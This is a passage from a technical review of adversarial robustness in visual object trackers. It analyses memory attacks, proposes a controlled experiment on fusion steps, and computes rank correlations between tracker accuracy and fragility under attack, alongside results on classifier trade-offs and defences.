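| MeMOTR | queries and a long-term memory | 69.6 | 37.7 | 45.8% |
| MOTR | queries | 55.1 | 40.4 | 26.7% |
| CO-MOT | queries | 64.3 | 49.3 | 23.4% |
| Samba | queries and a state-space memory | 62.5 | 54.9 | 12.1% |
| MOTRv2 | queries | 59.6 | 56.7 | 4.8% |

MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory, lost the most, but Samba also has a separate memory and lost less than MOTR and CO-MOT. On MOT17, a less crowded dataset, the memory attack lowered MeMOTR's HOTA from 67.4 to 41.6. Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false objects and does not target memory, lowered it almost as much, to 42.4.

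Removing the part of the loss that separates consecutive vectors weakened the memory attack on MOT17 by 10.2 HOTA points for MeMOTR and 13.6 for Samba. In one example video, a related attack that creates false queries altered frame 10 and made MeMOTR drop every track. New tracks began to appear only at frame 25, although the frames in between were clean. Bouzidi and colleagues also argue that memory can help, because combining several frames can dampen isolated noise. They did not compare these trackers with ones that match each frame separately. Trackers that follow many people can also start new tracks, which single-object trackers usually cannot do.

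### Isolating the fusion step

Siamese and transformer trackers usually differ in several ways besides attention. SiamRPN++ and OSTrack differ in backbone, pre-training, training videos and prediction head, any of which could affect the result as much as the fusion step does. The ReLU experiment shows that one ordinary component can have a large effect, although it tested adversarially trained classifiers and most trackers are not adversarially trained.

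Trackers also differ in input size. A colour search region of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, and one of 384 by 384 contains 442,368, so an attacker can change 2.25 times as many values in the larger crop at the same ε. The larger crop may also show the target in more detail, so a larger input could make a tracker either more or less robust overall.

To isolate fusion, an experiment would keep all these things the same and change only the step that compares template and search features. Researchers have already built suitable trackers for other purposes. Chen and colleagues replaced cross-attention in TransT with depth-wise correlation. *Search Multilayer Perceptron-Based Fusion for Efficient and Accurate Siamese Tracking* (2026) compares three ways to begin fusion in one tracker, using cross-attention, depth-wise convolution or a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully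 connected layers). It measures speed, and accuracy on GOT-10k, OTB100 and VOT2019. No published study appears to have run an adversarial attack on such matched trackers.

A suitable set could use a ResNet-50 backbone and a TransT head, with these fusion steps:

| Fusion step | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise correlation | – | baseline |
| One cross-attention layer, template to search | depth-wise correlation | attention in place of correlation |
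| Four cross-attention layers, template to search | one cross-attention layer | repeated comparison |
| Four cross-attention layers, both directions | four layers, template to search | noise entering the template features |

Extra layers that process each position separately could give all four versions a similar size and depth. The researchers would train each version several times on the same videos, because a small gap between single training runs could be due to chance. They would also need to match the number of output positions, since correlation normally produces a smaller map than attention does.

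All four versions could then face the same loss:

L = s_false − s_true + λ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

Here s_true is the highest score at a position on the target, and s_false is the highest score elsewhere. F(x) is the output of the fusion step for a search region x, and δ is the noise. Raising L favours a false position and moves the fused features away from their clean values. The attack would be adaptive because its gradients would pass through each version's own fusion step, and the researchers would choose the λ that gives the strongest attack on each version.

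Even this loss could miss a weakness in attention, because gradients through the attention weights are often small. Researchers could check by adding the attention loss of Lovisotto and colleagues to the attack on the versions with attention. If the attack then did much more damage, the shared loss alone would have made attention look more robust than it is.

The adversarial noise should range from well below one brightness level up to 10, because every version may fail when the noise is strong. A first test could give the tracker the correct crop on every frame, so that earlier mistakes don't affect the result. Running the tracker on full videos, where its own predictions set the crop, would then show how much worse the errors become. Random noise of the same strength and coarseness would serve as a control.

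Researchers could also freeze one backbone and share it across every version, so that the same attacked image produced the same features in each. They could then measure how far the noise moved those features and how much each fusion step enlarged or reduced the change. If correlation and attention both failed once the features had moved by a similar amount, the weakness would more likely come from the backbone.

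One-stream trackers need a different test because their fusion happens inside the backbone. Researchers could train the same vision transformer twice, with and without attention from template to search tokens, keeping the pre-training and head the same. The difference in the two models' performance under attack would then measure the effect of letting the search region alter the template.

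## Whether more accurate trackers are more fragile

Transformer trackers score higher than Siamese trackers on clean video, and in several tests they also lost a larger share of that score under attack. Saying that more accurate trackers are "more fragile" could mean that they lose a larger share of their score, or that they end up with a lower score than less accurate trackers. It could also mean, more strongly, that accuracy itself causes fragility. The same data can support one of these claims and contradict another.

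Under the IoU attack on GOT-10k, for example, ROMTrack lost 18.1% of its AO and SiamRPN lost 10.3%. ROMTrack was therefore more fragile by relative drop, but it still scored much higher under attack, with an AO of 0.597 compared with 0.364 for SiamRPN. The comparison does not show that higher accuracy caused the larger loss, because the trackers also differ in many other ways.

### Rank correlations by hand

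A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. For n trackers without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a tracker's two ranks. With seven trackers, the denominator is 7 × 48 = 336. The table ranks the seven trackers that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested under the IoU attack. Rank 1 is the highest clean AO, the largest relative drop or the highest retained AO.

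| Tracker | Clean AO | Relative drop | Retained AO | d², clean and drop | d², clean and retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TransT | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| MixFormer | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| PrDiMP | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| DiMP | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| SiamRPN | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| DaSiamRPN | 7 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 34 | 16 |

The correlation between clean AO and relative drop is 1 − 204/336 = 0.39, so the more accurate trackers tended to lose a larger share of their AO under attack. The correlation between clean AO and retained AO is 1 − 96/336 = 0.71, so they also tended to have higher AO after the attack.

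The same calculation for the seven trackers that Tian and colleagues tested under AMGA gives opposite signs on two datasets:

| Tracker | GOT-10k: clean | GOT-10k: drop | d² | LaSOT: clean | LaSOT: drop | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqTrack | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| TransT | 2 | 7 | 25 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| MixFormer | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| OSTrack | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| DiMP | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
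| SiamCAR | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| SiamRPN++ | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 42 | | | 80 |

Under the same attack, trackers with higher clean scores tended to lose a slightly larger share of their score on GOT-10k (correlation 0.25) and a smaller share on LaSOT (correlation −0.43).

Even within one experiment, the result depends on the score. The next table adds GOT-10k's two success rates, CSA and AMGA on OTB100.

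| Test | Trackers | Clean score and relative drop | Clean score and retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU attack, GOT-10k, SR0.5 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| IoU attack, GOT-10k, AO | 7 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| IoU attack, GOT-10k, SR0.75 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| CSA, GOT-10k, AO | 5 | −0.70 | 1.00 |
| AMGA, GOT-10k, AO | 7 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| AMGA, LaSOT, success | 7 | −0.43 | 0.71 |
| AMGA, OTB100, success | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

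The correlation between a tracker's accuracy and its relative drop ranges from −0.70 to 0.82. The correlation between accuracy and retained score is positive in every test except AMGA on OTB100. In these tests, more accurate trackers usually kept higher scores under attack, but whether they lost a larger share of their original score depended on the attack, the videos and the metric.

### Why seven trackers cannot settle it

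With seven unrelated trackers, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.79 or stronger, positive or negative, less than 5% of the time. The correlation of 0.39 for the IoU attack is far below that threshold, and the 0.71 for retained AO is also below it. If the true correlation were about 0.4, a study would need roughly 50 independent trackers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

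The correlation of 0.82 for SR0.75 passes the threshold, but it depends partly on SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN, whose clean SR0.75 is only about 0.1. Without them, the correlation is 0.60 among five trackers, and with so few trackers only a correlation of 1 or −1 would pass. It is also one result out of several, and testing enough scores will eventually produce a strong correlation by chance.

The AO correlation is sensitive to leaving out a single tracker. It falls from 0.39 to 0.09 without TransT and rises to 0.60 without DaSiamRPN.

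The seven trackers are also not independent. DaSiamRPN extends SiamRPN, PrDiMP extends DiMP, and Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe ROMTrack as a generalisation of MixFormer. A weakness that one tracker inherits from another would count twice. Averaging each of these pairs leaves four data points:

| Group | Average clean AO | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| TransT | 0.723 | 26.4% |
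| ROMTrack and MixFormer | 0.713 | 14.2% |
| PrDiMP and DiMP | 0.624 | 9.1% |
| SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN | 0.398 | 14.0% |

The correlation is now 0.80, but four items in random order would reach 0.80 or more one time in six. A change of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough to swap the ROMTrack and SiamRPN groups in the ranking by drop, which would lower the correlation to 0.40.

Research on classifiers offers a precedent for excluding related models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) considered the 24 highest-ranked models on a robustness leaderboard for a second round of tests. It excluded seven because each was one of two networks already in the study, a smaller variant of one, or built on the trained weights of one.

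### Floors, ceilings and small clean scores

Strong white-box attacks, such as RTAA and ABBG, drive every score towards zero, leaving no meaningful order among the trackers. The relative drop then depends mostly on the clean score, and the two can still correlate perfectly. TransT, SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN have the same order by clean AO and by relative drop under RTAA on GOT-10k, a correlation of 1, although all three failed. The order is reversed for TransT-M, ROMTrack and MixFormer under ABBG, a correlation of −1, because of differences of at most 0.025 in their retained AO.

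Zero accuracy also hides the effect of stronger noise, because accuracy can't fall any further. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a classifier trained on clean images got none of 10,000 attacked images right at noise budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Those results don't show how much noise below 0.1 the classifier could have withstood.

Weak attacks have the opposite problem, since an attack with no effect would leave every score unchanged and give a correlation of 1 between clean and retained scores. CSA removed less than 10% of the AO of four of the five trackers it ran on, so the perfect correlation between clean and retained AO under CSA mostly reflects gaps between the trackers that existed before the attack.

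Clean scores can also be too close to rank reliably. On OTB100, the seven clean scores in the AMGA tests range from 0.639 to 0.690, and TransT, OSTrack and SiamCAR are within 0.005 of one another. Tiny changes in clean scores could reorder these trackers, so the two correlations of zero are weak evidence that accuracy and fragility are unrelated.

A low clean score can inflate the percentage loss under attack, as it does for SiamRPN's SR0.75, but it can also limit that loss. A tracker that has lost its target may still overlap it by chance, especially in videos where the object hardly moves. If chance overlap alone gave an AO of 0.10, SiamRPN, with a clean AO of 0.406, could lose at most 75% of its score, while ROMTrack, at 0.729, could lose up to 86%. The more accurate tracker would then look more fragile even if the attack made both trackers lose their targets completely.

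### The trade-off in image classifiers

Many researchers have found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in adversarially trained classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this trade-off exists in a simple setting and argued that robust classifiers learn different features from standard ones.

For example, suppose an image has one sturdy feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time and that the attacker cannot change. It also has 100 faint features, each of which averages 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 30 or −30 with a standard deviation of 10, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every faint feature by 0.6 toward the wrong class, the two averages swap and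 the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness arises when adversarial training reduces a tracker's reliance on useful but fragile features, which lowers its accuracy on clean data. SiamRPN and ROMTrack were both trained on clean data, so their training did nothing to reduce their reliance on such features. SiamRPN's lower clean score is therefore not a result of training for robustness, and a tracker trained on clean data can be both inaccurate and fragile.

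Comparisons among clean-trained classifiers are closer to the comparison between trackers. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 such networks and searched for the smallest change that made each attack succeed. For a gradient attack aimed at a random wrong class, they fitted

smallest change = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

with pixel values from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, the formula gives about 9.6 levels for AlexNet, which has an accuracy of 56.9%, and 2.8 levels for NASNet, at 82.7%.

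The pattern is less general than the formula implies. Su and colleagues fitted it to six networks on the Pareto frontier, which no other network in the study beat on both accuracy and robustness. Among such networks, higher accuracy goes with lower robustness by definition. Off the frontier, a small MobileNet with an accuracy of only 59.1% was among the most vulnerable networks. Deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were generally more accurate than shallower ones and also slightly more robust, when robustness was measured by the largest change to any pixel. Su and colleagues also found that networks of the same family had similar robustness and that architecture mattered more than size.

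A smaller set of results in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) shows no clear trade-off among clean-trained networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 57.5% | 31.0% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 41.4% | 49.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 80.5% | 51.4% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 45.9% | 41.9% |

The most accurate network lost the smallest share of its accuracy and remained the most accurate, while the second most accurate lost the largest share and ended up the least accurate. Four networks are a small sample, but these results and those of Su and colleagues make it hard to argue that greater accuracy generally makes networks more fragile.

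### The clean cost of adversarial training

The loss of accuracy is easier to measure when researchers train models to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same or a closely related architecture. The gap was about twice as large, 17.9 points, when they were compared with the best ordinary model of any kind.

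The training method also affects how much accuracy a network loses as it becomes more robust. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied networks that recognise a place by matching a photograph to stored images, which is somewhat like matching a template. After three rounds of plain adversarial training, two networks had lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points after three rounds of the paper's own method. The most robust versions trained with the paper's method lost 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain adversarial training eventually reached higher robustness, but with roughly three times the loss of clean accuracy.

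Wu, Yu and colleagues left the weights of the SiamRPN++ tracker unchanged and adversarially trained a separate network to clean its input (*Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, 2024). The table gives the tracker's scores on clean video, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Input the defence processes | OTB100, success | LaSOT, success | VOT2018, EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
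| none | 0.695 | 0.496 | 0.352 |
| template | 0.672 (3.3%) | 0.501 (−1.0%) | 0.343 (2.6%) |
| search region | 0.640 (7.9%) | 0.432 (12.9%) | 0.245 (30.4%) |
| both | 0.644 (7.3%) | 0.455 (8.3%) | 0.248 (29.5%) |

Cleaning the template reduced performance slightly, while cleaning the search region reduced it much more. The large fall in EAO came mainly from extra failures, since VOT accuracy fell by only 3.3% when the defence processed the search region. Wu and colleagues suggest that the defence makes images unnatural for the tracker, and that processing both patches helps because they are then unnatural in the same way.

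The defence helped less when the attacker knew about it. Under CSA in the search region, SiamRPN++ scored 0.349 on OTB100 without the defence and 0.561 with it. When Wu and colleagues retrained CSA against the defended tracker, the score fell to 0.461, erasing about half of the gain. On VOT2018, the defended tracker failed more often under the retrained attack than the undefended one did under the original attack. Even this test may overstate the benefit, because they did not run a per-frame gradient attack such as RTAA.

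On OTB100, the search-region defence costs 0.055 on clean video and gains 0.112 under the retrained attack. If a fraction p of videos is under attack, the defence raises the average score only when

0.112p > 0.055(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about one third. A user who cares more about the worst case might still accept the cost.

Wu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training*, instead trained the tracker on attacked images, while keeping its features for clean and attacked images similar. They report better robustness to adaptive attacks than earlier defences, with a limited loss of accuracy on clean images. Both kinds of defence show that making a tracker more robust can reduce its accuracy, but not that the undefended trackers were fragile because they were accurate. To test that, researchers could train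 one design to several levels of clean accuracy, for instance by varying the amount of training data, and attack every version in the same way.

### What a comparison should report

Future comparisons could avoid most of these problems by reporting the following:

- The clean score and the retained score of every tracker, with the relative drop beside them.
- The score under random noise of the same strength and coarseness. In the AMGA tests, subtracting the loss from random noise moves the correlation between clean score and relative drop only from 0.25 to 0.21 on GOT-10k, and from −0.43 to −0.32 on LaSOT. For individual trackers, however, random noise sometimes caused most of the loss.
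- Results at several budgets, from one that barely affects the trackers to one that defeats them all.
- An adaptive attack, with a loss suited to each tracker's outputs and gradients that pass through any defence.
- The spread over repeated runs, and which trackers share a design or trained weights.

Several budgets also allow a measure like that of Su and colleagues, such as the smallest budget that halves the clean score. Take two invented trackers:

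| Budget ε | Tracker A, AO | Tracker B, AO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Tracker A has a higher AO than tracker B at budgets of 1 and 2, but A loses half its clean score before the budget reaches 2, while B still has more than half of its clean score. Both trackers fail at ε = 8, so testing only that budget would not reveal either difference.
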